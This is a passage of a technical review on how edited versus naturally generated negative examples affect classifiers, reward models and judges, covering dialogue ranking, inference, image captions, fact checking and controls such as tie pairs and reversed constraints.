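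A more specific explanation comes from the density-ratio argument. A randomly injected error is usually a step to which the model assigns low probability, so low probability is a useful cue in training. The model's own errors are steps to which it assigned enough probability to generate them, so the cue is less useful for detecting them. If this is right, a separate classifier would be less affected, because its predictions differ from those of the model that made the error. But it could still miss errors that both models tend to make.

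The LessWrong post *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* describes an experiment that suggests the opposite. A model was trained to confess that an answer was wrong, where the answer was either its own mistake or one it never gave. The question, format and phrasing stayed the same. The post reports that training on answers the model never gave generalised better. Neither this experiment nor Wu and colleagues' trained a separate classifier, so neither shows which kind of error would train one better.

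### When positives and negatives have different authors

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *More is Less* how easily training can exploit differences between texts by different authors. They used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. In another, the model being trained wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one.

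A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. During DPO, the loss on these pairs fell close to zero within the first few steps, which suggests that the models learned the same differences. On 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, the models trained on GPT-4o's responses gave fully harmful answers 54% of the time on average, compared with 14% for the models trained on their own responses.

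Part of that gap may come from the reward model, which the second version used to choose the pairs and the first did not. A third version is a fairer comparison, because it used the same reward model to choose the best and worst responses from a pool written by 11 models. Its average was 22%, so mixing responses from different models still seems to have done some harm.

The difference between authors was also hard to explain. When human-chosen responses replaced GPT-4o's, matching the two sides' average length lowered the rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and matching the responses' relevance to the prompt left it at 53%. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the source of the pairs made almost no difference. This may be because the safety training depended more on the feature that the shortcut replaced, but Wang and colleagues didn't establish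 the cause.

For instruction following, these results favour having the same model write both the passing and failing responses. Omitting a constraint from the prompt to get the failing responses does this naturally. However, the two prompts still differ, which can cause differences between the responses beyond whether they meet the constraint.

### Detectors that transferred anyway

Some classifiers trained on artificial errors work on natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) presents detectors for false statements in scientific peer reviews. They were trained only on errors inserted by a language model. On 1,161 real reviews, the detector based on Qwen3-32B found all 20 genuine errors that human annotators identified. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 83%. The detector also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the error-free cases, or roughly 250 false alarms if each genuine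 error was in a separate review.

The detectors didn't seem to depend on the style of the model that inserted the errors. Their performance stayed almost the same on test sets made by two other models. On the first of three tasks, F1, which combines precision and recall, changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This test rules out reliance on patterns specific to one model, but the detectors could still rely on traces that all three models leave when they insert an error.

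*World Models in Words* (2026) tested a vision-language model that had learned to prefer correct descriptions of physical events to edited ones. Its accuracy dropped moderately, from 79% on kinds of edits it hadn't trained on to 71% when the wrong description was a natural error. The natural errors often involved several steps or some ambiguity, which the edits lacked.

A classifier trained on natural failures also has to work across models, because developers often collect the failures from one model and use the classifier on another. The evidence for this is encouraging. The detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* was trained only on mathematical answers by GPT-4o-mini, but also worked on answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that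 use a language model's internal state, on one model's text. The probes could also detect invented names and facts in other models' text, although they did worse on text by larger models. A larger model may state a correct fact that the probe's smaller model never learned, which makes the fact hard to distinguish from an invention.

Developers can combine sources of negatives. For its image-related training, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used both responses into which a language model had inserted errors and Llama 3's own rejected outputs. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) took wrong answers to mathematical problems from the model's own attempts where possible. They edited an answer, for example by reversing a sign, only when the problem was so easy that the model kept getting it right. The same approach would suit c2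 and c3, which models seldom break when the prompt states them.

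## What edited negatives taught classifiers in dialogue, inference, image captioning and fact checking

Researchers in other fields have used edited negatives for longer and have tested what classifiers learn from them. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used far weaker models than today's. But several of the problems researchers found come from how the data is built, so a stronger classifier won't necessarily avoid them.

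### Dialogue: edits compared with fresh replies

A response selection model chooses a chatbot's next reply by scoring each candidate against the conversation so far. Developers used to train these models with real replies as positives and random replies from other conversations as negatives. The negatives were rarely on topic, so the models learned to accept almost any on-topic reply.

Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, compared two ways of making harder negatives:

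- **Filling blanks:** They took the true reply, or another utterance related to the conversation, and blanked out at least two passages. A model then filled the blanks as if the text belonged to a different, randomly chosen conversation.
- **Keyword guidance:** A model wrote a whole new reply to a random conversation, but had to use one to three keywords from the real one. For a question about how long it took to get a licence, it wrote "We will bring our license and documents."

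Filling blanks is a form of editing, though the changes were larger than the minimal edits described earlier. Keyword guidance is closer to omission, because the model isn't given the conversation its reply is supposed to fit. Both methods used models built on GPT-2, so a large difference in model strength doesn't distort the comparison.

The researchers trained classifiers on random negatives plus an equal number of harder ones. They tested them on two sets of unsuitable replies, one that people had written to resemble suitable replies and one drawn at random. They also measured how well the classifiers' scores correlated with human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them written by dialogue systems. These are the results for classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018:

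| Harder negatives in training | Accuracy, human-written test | Accuracy, random test | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.30 |
| Rule-based edits | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.32 |
| Filling blanks | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.34 |
| Keyword guidance | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.38 |
| Written by people | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.35 |

On the human-written test, filling blanks and keyword guidance performed about equally well. Filling blanks scored a point higher with a second type of classifier, while keyword guidance ranked the right reply first more often with a third. Keyword guidance did better on the ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it produced more varied mistakes, since filling blanks can only alter existing utterances.

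The choice of test also changed the ranking of the other methods. Negatives written by people gave the best accuracy on a test written the same way, but not the best match with the ratings. The rule-based edits, which swapped names, numbers and pronouns or negated sentences, did not help on the human-written test but helped a little on the ratings. Gupta and colleagues think this is because dialogue systems make more of the factual errors that these rules imitate.

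A year later, *PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) replaced these methods with a prompt. The researchers showed GPT-3 two conversations, each with five unsuitable replies written by people, and asked for "five irrelevant responses containing keywords" of a third conversation. This cost about 3 cents per conversation, roughly a tenth of what people would have charged.

Lee and colleagues then measured how often a BERT model ranked the right reply above five unsuitable ones written by people. It did so 93.7% of the time after training on GPT-3's negatives, compared with 85.6% for filling blanks, 84.2% for keyword guidance and 95.4% for negatives written by people. The comparison is weak evidence about editing because GPT-3 was much larger than the GPT-2 models behind the older methods and had been given examples from the same collection as the test. In a separate experiment, the score was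 92.8% with two examples in the prompt and 84.1% with none. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-3 writing suitable replies by mistake, but GPT-3 may also have learned the style of the test from the examples.

One variation on the prompt also gave GPT-3 a suitable reply to work from. This comes closer to comparing edits with fresh text, although GPT-3 still wrote new replies rather than editing the suitable one. Including the suitable reply didn't improve the scores, which went from 94.1% to 94.0% on the human-written test and from 87.7% to 85.7% on random replies.

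Small changes in the wording had larger effects. When asked for "negative" instead of "irrelevant" responses, GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative ones. A developer who asks for a "negative" water notice could easily make the same mistake.

Human judges also checked 500 replies from each source to see whether any were accidentally suitable. They judged 4.2% of GPT-3's replies suitable, along with 2.4% of those made by filling blanks and 1.4% of those written by people. As one would expect, fresh text was accidentally suitable somewhat more often than edited text, although the difference could be due to chance.

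For instruction following, these results suggest that text written from scratch can train a classifier about as well as edited text, if it is similar enough to a good response to be hard to classify. A useful negative for c2 would invite residents to phone without giving the number. The low rates of accidental suitability don't apply to instruction following, because a reply written for one conversation rarely suits another, but a notice written without the instruction to be friendly will probably be friendly anyway.

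### Inference and sentiment: learning only what the edits change

In *natural language inference*, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). On SNLI, a standard dataset, a classifier that received only the second sentence was right about 69% of the time, where guessing would score about a third. It could do this because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using "no" or "never" mostly in contradictions.

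Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to remove such clues by editing examples. They paid people to change each example's label without making unnecessary changes. The examples included film reviews, which people edited from positive to negative or the reverse. The work cost $10,778, and each review took about five minutes to edit.

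The edits removed the clue they were aimed at. After training on originals and edits together, a classifier that received only the second sentence did little better than guessing. The results for film reviews show why it matters to include both. These are the accuracies of a small neural network trained to recognise whether a review is positive:

| Training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
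|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edits | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

An edited review keeps most of the original text, including details that happened to go with the old label. If horror films tend to get bad reviews, the edited reviews of horror films tend to be good ones. A classifier trained only on edits can learn this reversed pattern and then fail on ordinary reviews. In the combined data, the two patterns cancel out. BERT's accuracy dropped less than the small network's when each was trained on one set and tested on the other.

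#### No better than ordinary examples

The benefit was harder to find on new kinds of text. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three sets of inference examples. The first had 1,700 original examples, the second had those originals plus edited versions of them (8,300 in total), and the third had 8,300 unedited examples.

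On MNLI, a dataset drawn from more varied sources, adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 ordinary examples worked just as well, probably because edits repeat most of the original wording. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

The edits also made the model more vulnerable to one shortcut. When Huang, Liu and Bowman added the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, the model trained with edits did worse than either of the others. They suspect that the edits had strengthened a link between negation words and contradictions already in the original examples.

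#### Why unedited evidence disappears

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain these mixed results with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. Two features, r₁ and r₂, are real evidence about the label, and a third, s, is a shortcut. In ordinary data, all three tend to have the same sign as y, so a classifier can't distinguish the evidence from the shortcut.

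Now suppose that each edit flips the label by changing r₁, and leaves r₂ and s alone. The typical signs are then:

| Example | Label y | r₁ | r₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | + | + | + |
| Edit of that original | −1 | − | + | + |
| Original | −1 | − | − | − |
| Edit of that original | +1 | + | − | − |

Only r₁ always agrees with the label. Both r₂ and s agree with it half the time, so a linear model trained on this data gives them no weight. The edits stopped the model from learning the shortcut s, as intended, but they also stopped it from learning to use r₂, which was real evidence.

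The loss can outweigh the gain. In a special case analysed by Joshi and He, the shortcut is as strong as r₁ and r₂ together in the training data but unrelated to the label in the test data. If r₁ carries a third of the real evidence, the model trained with edits has a mean squared error of 0.25 relative to a model that uses all the evidence and no shortcuts. A model trained without edits has an error of 0.17, even though it still relies partly on the shortcut. Training with edits that also changed r₂ would have reduced the error to zero.

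To test the argument, the researchers sorted the edits collected by Kaushik and colleagues by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of one type, or on 1,400 ordinary examples, and then tested it on several types of edit:

| Training data | Insertions | Word replacements | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
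| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Compared with training on ordinary examples, training on insertions raised scores on insertions but lowered scores on negations by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that overlaps with several others, did much less harm. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the training set included more types of edit but stayed at 1,400 examples.

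Narrow edits sometimes helped. In a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including the four absent from training. But edits became less useful as models improved. Trained on the full set of edited inference examples, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, about the same as the 59.7% it scored after training on ordinary examples. The stronger RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

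Larger edits are one way to get more variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model rewrote film reviews more freely. A classifier trained on these reviews did better than one trained on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues in most tests on other kinds of text, but worse on tests made of human edits. The 2026 caption experiments by Li and colleagues fit the same argument, since the choice of edits changed what the classifier could judge.

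#### The same problem with constraints

In the data for an instruction-following classifier, the edits usually only turn compliant responses into failing ones, not the reverse. The argument still applies, because any feature the edits don't change is equally common among the positives and the negatives.

Suppose every edited negative for c2 deletes the phone number. "Contains 555-0142" and "contains a phone number" then separate the two sets equally well, and the classifier might accept a notice with the wrong number. If every edited negative for c4 removes the greeting and the thanks but leaves the sentences between them unchanged, the classifier can't learn that those sentences matter too. It might accept this notice:

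> Hi everyone! The water will be off on Tuesday. Fill a jug or go without. Don't call 555-0142 unless it's urgent. Thank you!

Omission negatives hold nothing fixed, so those that do fail can fail in many ways. This gives the classifier more kinds of evidence to learn from, but also more shortcuts to learn.

An instruction-following classifier has one advantage over an inference classifier, which always performs the same task, because it receives the constraint as text and trains on thousands of different ones. It might learn from other constraints that a number has to match exactly, even if every edit for c2 is a deletion. None of these experiments tested that kind of transfer.

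### Images and captions: rejecting harmless changes

CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, often can't tell "a brown dog and a white frisbee" from "a white dog and a brown frisbee". Many researchers tried to fix this by training it on hard negatives, which are captions in which a rule or a language model has swapped, replaced or added a few words. Test scores rose sharply, but later work found two problems with these gains.

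#### Negatives that give themselves away

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that models could pass the tests without using the images. They had two text-only models, one that judges plausibility and one that checks grammar, each pick the better of two captions. On nine of ten test tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 versions of CLIP. Simple rules had generated the false captions, producing sentences like "The grass is eating the horse."

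To build a new test, the researchers had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible false captions, and people removed any that were true of the image. The researchers then discarded examples until neither text-only model favoured the true captions over the false ones, and both scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

They used the old and new tests to compare CLIP trained on ordinary captions with CLIP trained on ordinary captions plus one type of edit:

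| Type of edit in training | Old test, without edits | Old test, with edits | New test, without edits | New test, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Swap two words | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Add "not" or "no" | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

Both tests used the same type of edit as the training data, except in the last row, where the new test added an object or a detail instead of a negation. Adding negations to the training data produced a nearly perfect score on the old test but almost no improvement on the new one. The model had probably learned to treat captions containing "not" as false. Training on replacements and swaps did improve scores on the new test, but only by about a fifth as much as on the old one.

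#### Negatives that make every change look wrong

A classifier can still learn the wrong thing from a fluent negative. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested CLIP models on rewordings that keep a caption true. One image had the original caption "cutting board next to pan", the true rewording "cutting board near pan" and the false caption "cutting board far from pan". A model passed only if it scored both true captions above the false one.

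These are the results for replaced words and phrases:

| Model | Original beats false caption | Original and rewording both beat it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| DAC-LLM (trained on hard negatives) | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

The stricter test lowered every model's score, and DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to 2. DAC-LLM had learned to score changed captions lower whether or not they were still true. On average, it scored harmless rewordings (0.131) slightly below false captions (0.134), and both below the originals (0.160).

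Kamath and colleagues attribute this oversensitivity to the training data. Every edited caption in training was false, so the model could reduce its loss by detecting edits, regardless of whether they changed the meaning. In terms of the density ratio, signs of editing counted fully against a caption because the positives included no harmless edits.

Adding ordinary paraphrases to the positives doesn't solve the problem. DAC-LLM was already trained on several correct captions for each image, but their wording was quite different from the original, so a small change still signaled a false caption. The researchers therefore trained CLIP on 591,753 captions, each with one small edit that made it false and another, written by Llama 2, that kept it true.

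Compared with training on the false edits alone, this raised the score on the stricter test from 55.7% to 58.0% for replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swaps. For replacements, the share of cases where the model ranked the false caption between the two true ones fell from 21.0% to 16.9%. But the model's score for telling original captions from false ones also fell, from 73.9% to 69.0%. The improvement was specific to the type of edit, as a model trained on harmless swaps but no harmless replacements scored only 51.6% on replacements.

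#### Later results

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that some of these models are oversensitive, but also that others avoid the problem. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, compared many models on the test by Hsieh and colleagues and on a later version, SugarCrepe++, which has two correct captions per image. These are the scores for replaced words:

| Model | One correct caption | Two correct captions |
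|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5% | 53.7% |
| NegCLIP | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| CLIC | 85.8% | 76.6% |
| C²LIP (no hard negatives) | 88.3% | 79.7% |

All but the first and last of these models were trained on hard negatives. Once there were two correct captions, DAC-LLM fell well below CLIP, NegCLIP stayed level with CLIP, and CLIC did better than CLIP. CLIC's training data has four correct captions for every false one, so a new wording is no longer a sign that a caption is wrong (*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2025). However, CLIC did slightly worse than CLIP on a version of the test that compares the captions without an image.

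Pham and colleagues trained their model, C²LIP, without edited captions. It learned to match each image with short phrases from its true caption, such as "a red couch". Part of its lead comes from starting with a stronger model than CLIP, but that model scored 73.5% with two correct captions after additional training on the same captions without the new method.

*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) reports small gains from making several edits to the same caption, such as a rise from 69.0% to 70.3% on replaced attributes. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026), automatically generated hard negatives improved results on familiar data but often lowered them on unfamiliar data. One model's score fell from 30.0 to 24.0, and the paper suggests shortcuts as the reason.

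#### What this means for edited responses

An instruction-following classifier could become oversensitive in the same way if a language model edits only the negatives. Changing "call us on 555-0142" to "ring us on 555-0142" does not affect c2, but the classifier's training data may contain no small edits that leave the constraint intact. If the classifier supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, it would penalise harmless choices of wording.

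The problem should be milder than it was for CLIP. Captions are short and similar in style, so an unusual word stands out, whereas responses to instructions vary widely even before editing. CLIP also compresses a caption into a single list of numbers before comparing it with the image, while a classifier built on a language model can compare each part of the response with the constraint directly. However, just as some negative captions can be recognised without the image, a classifier can recognise some negative responses without knowing the constraint, for example from an awkwardly inserted "unfortunately".

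### Fact checking: edits that miss the real mistakes

Models that summarise articles sometimes state things that the article doesn't support. In 2020, Kryściński and colleagues trained a classifier called FactCC to catch such errors without any human labels. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) sets out how they made the training data:

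1. Take a sentence from an article.
2. To make a positive, translate it into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning.
3. To make a negative, negate the sentence, or swap a name, number or pronoun for another.

FactCC therefore already had the reworded positives that many of the image models lacked. Its weakness was the limited range of its negatives. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), another survey, reports that the method brought some improvement but that it is hard to simulate every type of error.

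Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, checked whether such negatives resemble real mistakes. They looked at two types of synthetic error. The first came from FactCC's edits. For the second, they had a model paraphrase a correct summary, took its tenth-best attempt, and treated any new information in it as wrong. This second type is closer to generation than to editing, because the model produced the errors itself.

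They then sorted these errors by hand and compared them with errors in real summaries. The real errors depended heavily on the task. In one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 60% of the errors were facts that appeared nowhere in the article. Only 14% of the longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had an error, and most of those errors came from compressing or merging sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

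Neither type of synthetic error matched these patterns. FactCC's edits swap names and numbers within a sentence but don't merge two sentences into a false one. Goyal and Durrett report that classifiers trained on the synthetic errors performed poorly on real ones. Human labels for individual words and phrases worked better, but a classifier trained on labelled errors from the BBC summaries still didn't work well on the CNN and Daily Mail ones.

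In studies from 2025 and 2026, the detectors in *HalluPeer* caught genuine errors after training only on inserted ones, but the small models that Wu and colleagues trained often did not. A current language model can insert a much wider range of errors than FactCC's rules could, but someone still has to decide which errors to ask for.

The same mismatch is likely for soft constraints. An editing model told to make a water notice unfriendly may write something openly rude, while a model that fails c4 naturally is more likely to sound stiff or official. A classifier trained on the rude notices could pass the stiff ones. Omission negatives might be closer to natural failures, since a model produces them while writing normally, but the paraphrases that Goyal and Durrett tested had the same advantage and didn't match real errors either.

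This is less of a problem for hard constraints. A notice either contains "unfortunately" or doesn't, so inserting the word breaks c3 exactly as a natural failure does, even if the word sits differently in the sentence. The poor transfer between the two sets of news summaries suggests caution with natural failures too, because a classifier trained on failures from one kind of task may miss those from another.

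## Controls on how negatives are made, and tests of the trained classifier

Developers can prevent some of these problems while building the training set and find others by testing the classifier on responses unlike those it trained on.

### Check each negative with a separate model

A negative is mislabeled if the edit didn't break the constraint or if the response complied by accident. To catch these cases, a developer can have a program or a second model check each response and discard any that comply.

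Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Promptriever*, needed such a check when they trained a search model to follow instructions. For example, a search for James Cameron's films might come with an instruction to exclude films with a co-director. They had GPT-4o write passages that matched a query but broke the added instruction. In early tests, only about two in three passages did so. A smaller model, FollowIR-7B, then filtered the passages. It agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 75% of the time, though these figures come from only 64 and 32 judgments, respectively.

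How well a filter works depends on how many labels were wrong at the start. Suppose a checker flags 75% of real failures, about what Gemini 2.5 Pro managed on soft constraints, and wrongly flags 10% of compliant responses. The developer starts with 1,000 negatives and keeps those the checker flags:

| Wrong labels at the start | Real failures kept | Compliant responses kept | Wrong labels afterwards |
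|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 675 | 10 | 1% |
| 33% | 500 | 33 | 6% |
| 80% | 150 | 80 | 35% |

The last row uses the earlier assumption about c4, that 80% of notices are friendly without any instruction. Even after filtering, more than a third of those negatives would have the wrong label.

The filter also discards a quarter of the real failures, probably the subtle ones. The classifier then never trains on failures that are hard for the checker to detect. Having people label a sample of the discarded responses would recover some of these failures.

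The checker should be a different model from the editor, since the refiner in *SPaR* rated its own repairs too highly. It should also judge one constraint at a time, which helped Qwen-3-32B catch more failures in tests by Zeng and colleagues. This takes one call per constraint, so a water notice needs four. Those calls also show whether an edit for c4 has removed the phone number.

### Give both labels the same authors and the same kinds of edit

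If one model writes all the positives and all the negatives, the classifier can't use the writer's style to tell them apart. Using several models gives the classifier more varied examples, but each model should then write the same share of the positives as of the negatives. This rules out taking good responses from an existing collection and having a new model write only the bad ones.

Using the same author for the positive and negative responses doesn't remove the traces of editing, because only the negatives have been rewritten. The editing model should therefore make harmless edits to the positives too, such as changing "call us" to "ring us".

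A few harmless edits may not be enough. In the earlier invented example, a classifier passed a curt notice because it lacked the editing model's style, which appeared in 90% of the negatives and 10% of the positives. If the model also edited half the positives, the style would appear in 50% of them. The odds of failure would then be

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.8

That is a failure probability of 0.44, up from 0.31 but still a pass. Editing every positive would raise it to 0.80.

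The harmless edits should also resemble the harmful ones. If the negatives for c3 have "unfortunately" inserted, some positives should have "regrettably" inserted in the same place, so that an awkward insertion appears under both labels. For c2, where the edit deletes the phone number, the developer can delete some other detail from the positives.

Harmless edits need checking as well. For *MCJudgeBench*, a language model produced two versions of each of 141 responses, one with local rewording and one with the content rearranged. Human reviewers kept 201 of the 282 versions. They rejected the others, mostly because the constraints left little room for a meaningful change. Harmless edits can also make a classifier less sensitive to real failures, as happened with CLIP.

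### Train on pairs that should tie

A developer training a reward model on pairs can include pairs whose two responses should get equal scores. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) built Crome around this idea in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Gemini 2.0 Flash listed the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrote an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. These rewrites gave ordinary pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer.

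For the ties, the researchers moved two answers to an unrelated question. If the new question is about the capital of Peru, a water notice with a phone number is no better than one without. Any difference in length or style between the two is irrelevant as well. With Δ as the difference between their scores and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the loss for a tie is

L = −½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A model that consistently scores longer answers higher therefore has a higher loss on these pairs.

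Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. They compared it with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the question. These are the scores with Gemma-2-9B as the underlying model:

| Training method | Bradley–Terry model | Model that compares two answers directly |
|---|---|---|
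| Standard | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 87.8% |

On reWordBench, which changes the wording or formatting of the same kind of test without changing the meaning, the direct-comparison version of Crome did best on 21 of 23 types of change, without having been trained on them. But on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, Crome's Bradley–Terry version scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

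Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of tie. One paired an answer with its paraphrase, and another rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one. Every version with ties did better than the one without. The version with unrelated questions scored best on RewardBench, and the version with matched content scored best on reWordBench. The researchers warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's content, whereas moving the answer to another question cannot.

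### Reuse each edited response under its other constraints

Constraints offer a similar control without tie labels, because an edited notice can also serve as a positive for the constraints it still meets. Traces of the edit then appear in both negatives and positives, depending on the constraint. Ren and colleagues' chain of responses uses the same principle.

One compliant water notice and four edited versions, each breaking a different constraint, give 4 negatives and 16 positives. To balance the labels, the developer can keep one positive from each edited notice and none from the original. This leaves four positives and four negatives, with one of each from every edited notice.

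This control can create a new cue, though. Each edited notice breaks exactly one constraint, so a classifier could learn to predict that the phone number is present whenever "unfortunately" appears. Natural failures often break several constraints at once, and that prediction would then be wrong. Some training responses should therefore break two or more constraints.

### Match length, unless length is the constraint

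Suppose 600 of 1,000 negatives and 400 of 1,000 positives are short, and the rest are long. To match the lengths, the developer can keep 400 short and 400 long responses from each set, which discards a fifth of the data. The developer has to do this separately for each type of constraint, because lengths can match overall and still differ within a type.

Because c1 is a word limit, matching the lengths of positives and negatives would remove the violation. The developer can instead keep the notice and change the limit. A 53-word notice is a positive for "at most 60 words" and a negative for "at most 50 words".

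### Keep the response and change the requirement

Changing the requirement gives the same text both labels, so no feature of the response alone can predict the label. It takes two responses and two requirements to do this properly:

| Response | "At most 60 words" | "At least 61 words" |
|---|---|---|
| 53-word notice | 1 | 0 |
| 70-word notice | 0 | 1 |

A classifier trained on only the first row could learn to predict failure from the words "at least". Adding the second row also gives each requirement one positive and one negative.

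Adding the two kinds of cue together doesn't help either. Suppose a classifier's score is g(o) + h(c), where g depends only on the response and h only on the constraint, and a positive score means a pass. Let o and o′ be the two notices, and c and c′ the two requirements. The correct labels require

g(o) + h(c) > 0 and g(o′) + h(c′) > 0

g(o) + h(c′) < 0 and g(o′) + h(c) < 0

The two scores on the first line add up to the same total as the two on the second, but one total would have to be positive and the other negative. To get all four right, the classifier has to use the response and the constraint in combination.

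Some cues that combine the requirement and the response can still mislead the classifier. If the developer changes "mention the lift" to "mention the car park", a classifier can succeed by looking for shared words without checking what the notice says about them. Changing "mention the lift" to "do not mention the lift" removes that cue, because both versions share the same words with the notice. A carelessly changed requirement can also produce a wrong label. For example, a notice that fails "a friendly tone" will usually fail "a warm tone" too.

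#### Reward models that ignored the instruction

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, used changed requirements mainly as a test, which they called Contrast Instructions. They collected pairs of similar instructions with different correct responses, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. They then tested reward models built on LLaMA-7B:

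| Task | Reward models | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right response to an instruction | 53.6% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Choose the right instruction for a response | 49.4% | 81.7% | 50% |

The second result is partly due to the Bradley–Terry loss, which only compares responses to the same instruction, so scores under different instructions may not be comparable. But the loss can't explain the first result, where the instruction stays the same. The models tested are old and small, and current ones would probably do much better, but the test is still an easy way to check whether a classifier uses the constraint at all.

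#### Reversing the constraints that a response breaks

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used reversed constraints to train the model that writes the responses. They sampled five responses to a prompt and had GPT-4o-mini judge each response against each constraint. They then took two responses whose results differed and reversed every constraint that the first one broke. For example, if that response was too long for "fewer than 200 words", they changed the prompt to "at least 200 words". The first response now met every constraint, so it could serve as the preferred one. Swapping the roles of the two responses gave a second training pair.

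Reversal avoids a long search for perfect responses because it always makes one available. The five original samples included a perfect response for 59% of prompts with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of prompts with five or more.

Training with reversed constraints also produced better models than ordinary DPO. On SysBench, which tests instructions that apply throughout a conversation, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.1 after training with reversed constraints and 62.5 after ordinary DPO. With 5,000 training pairs for each method, it met 83.5% and 80.6% of individual constraints, respectively.

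Llama met 83.2% of constraints after training on pairs that differed on at least three constraints, but 80.9% after training on pairs that differed on only one. Huang and colleagues think the larger gap helps because a single mistake by the judge is less likely to reverse the ranking. A response-level classifier can't benefit in the same way, since it needs a correct label for each constraint.

Some constraints have no usable opposite. The first three in the water notice are easy to reverse, but c4 is not. A neutral notice would fail both the friendly and the unfriendly version. "Do not be friendly" is a true opposite, but hardly anyone would ask for it.

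#### Writing a good response to an altered instruction

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) changed the instruction before generating the negative. Mixtral first answered a user's instruction, then wrote a similar but different instruction and a good response to it. That second response became the rejected response to the original instruction. The same model wrote both responses, and both were meant to be good answers to their own instructions.

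They used the pairs to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge that explains its reasoning before choosing between two responses. They sampled 15 verdicts from the judge for each pair and kept one that matched the intended ranking. If none did, they dropped the pair. This removes some mislabeled pairs, but also some of the hardest correctly labeled ones. Llama's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds.

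They also tried asking directly for a bad response to the original instruction. A judge trained on those pairs scored 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for one trained on responses to altered instructions. This may be the closest existing comparison between deliberate failures and failures that arise when a model is trying to write well. But it doesn't test minimal edits against omission, because the bad responses didn't have to stay close to the good ones, and the altered instructions changed a requirement rather than withholding it.

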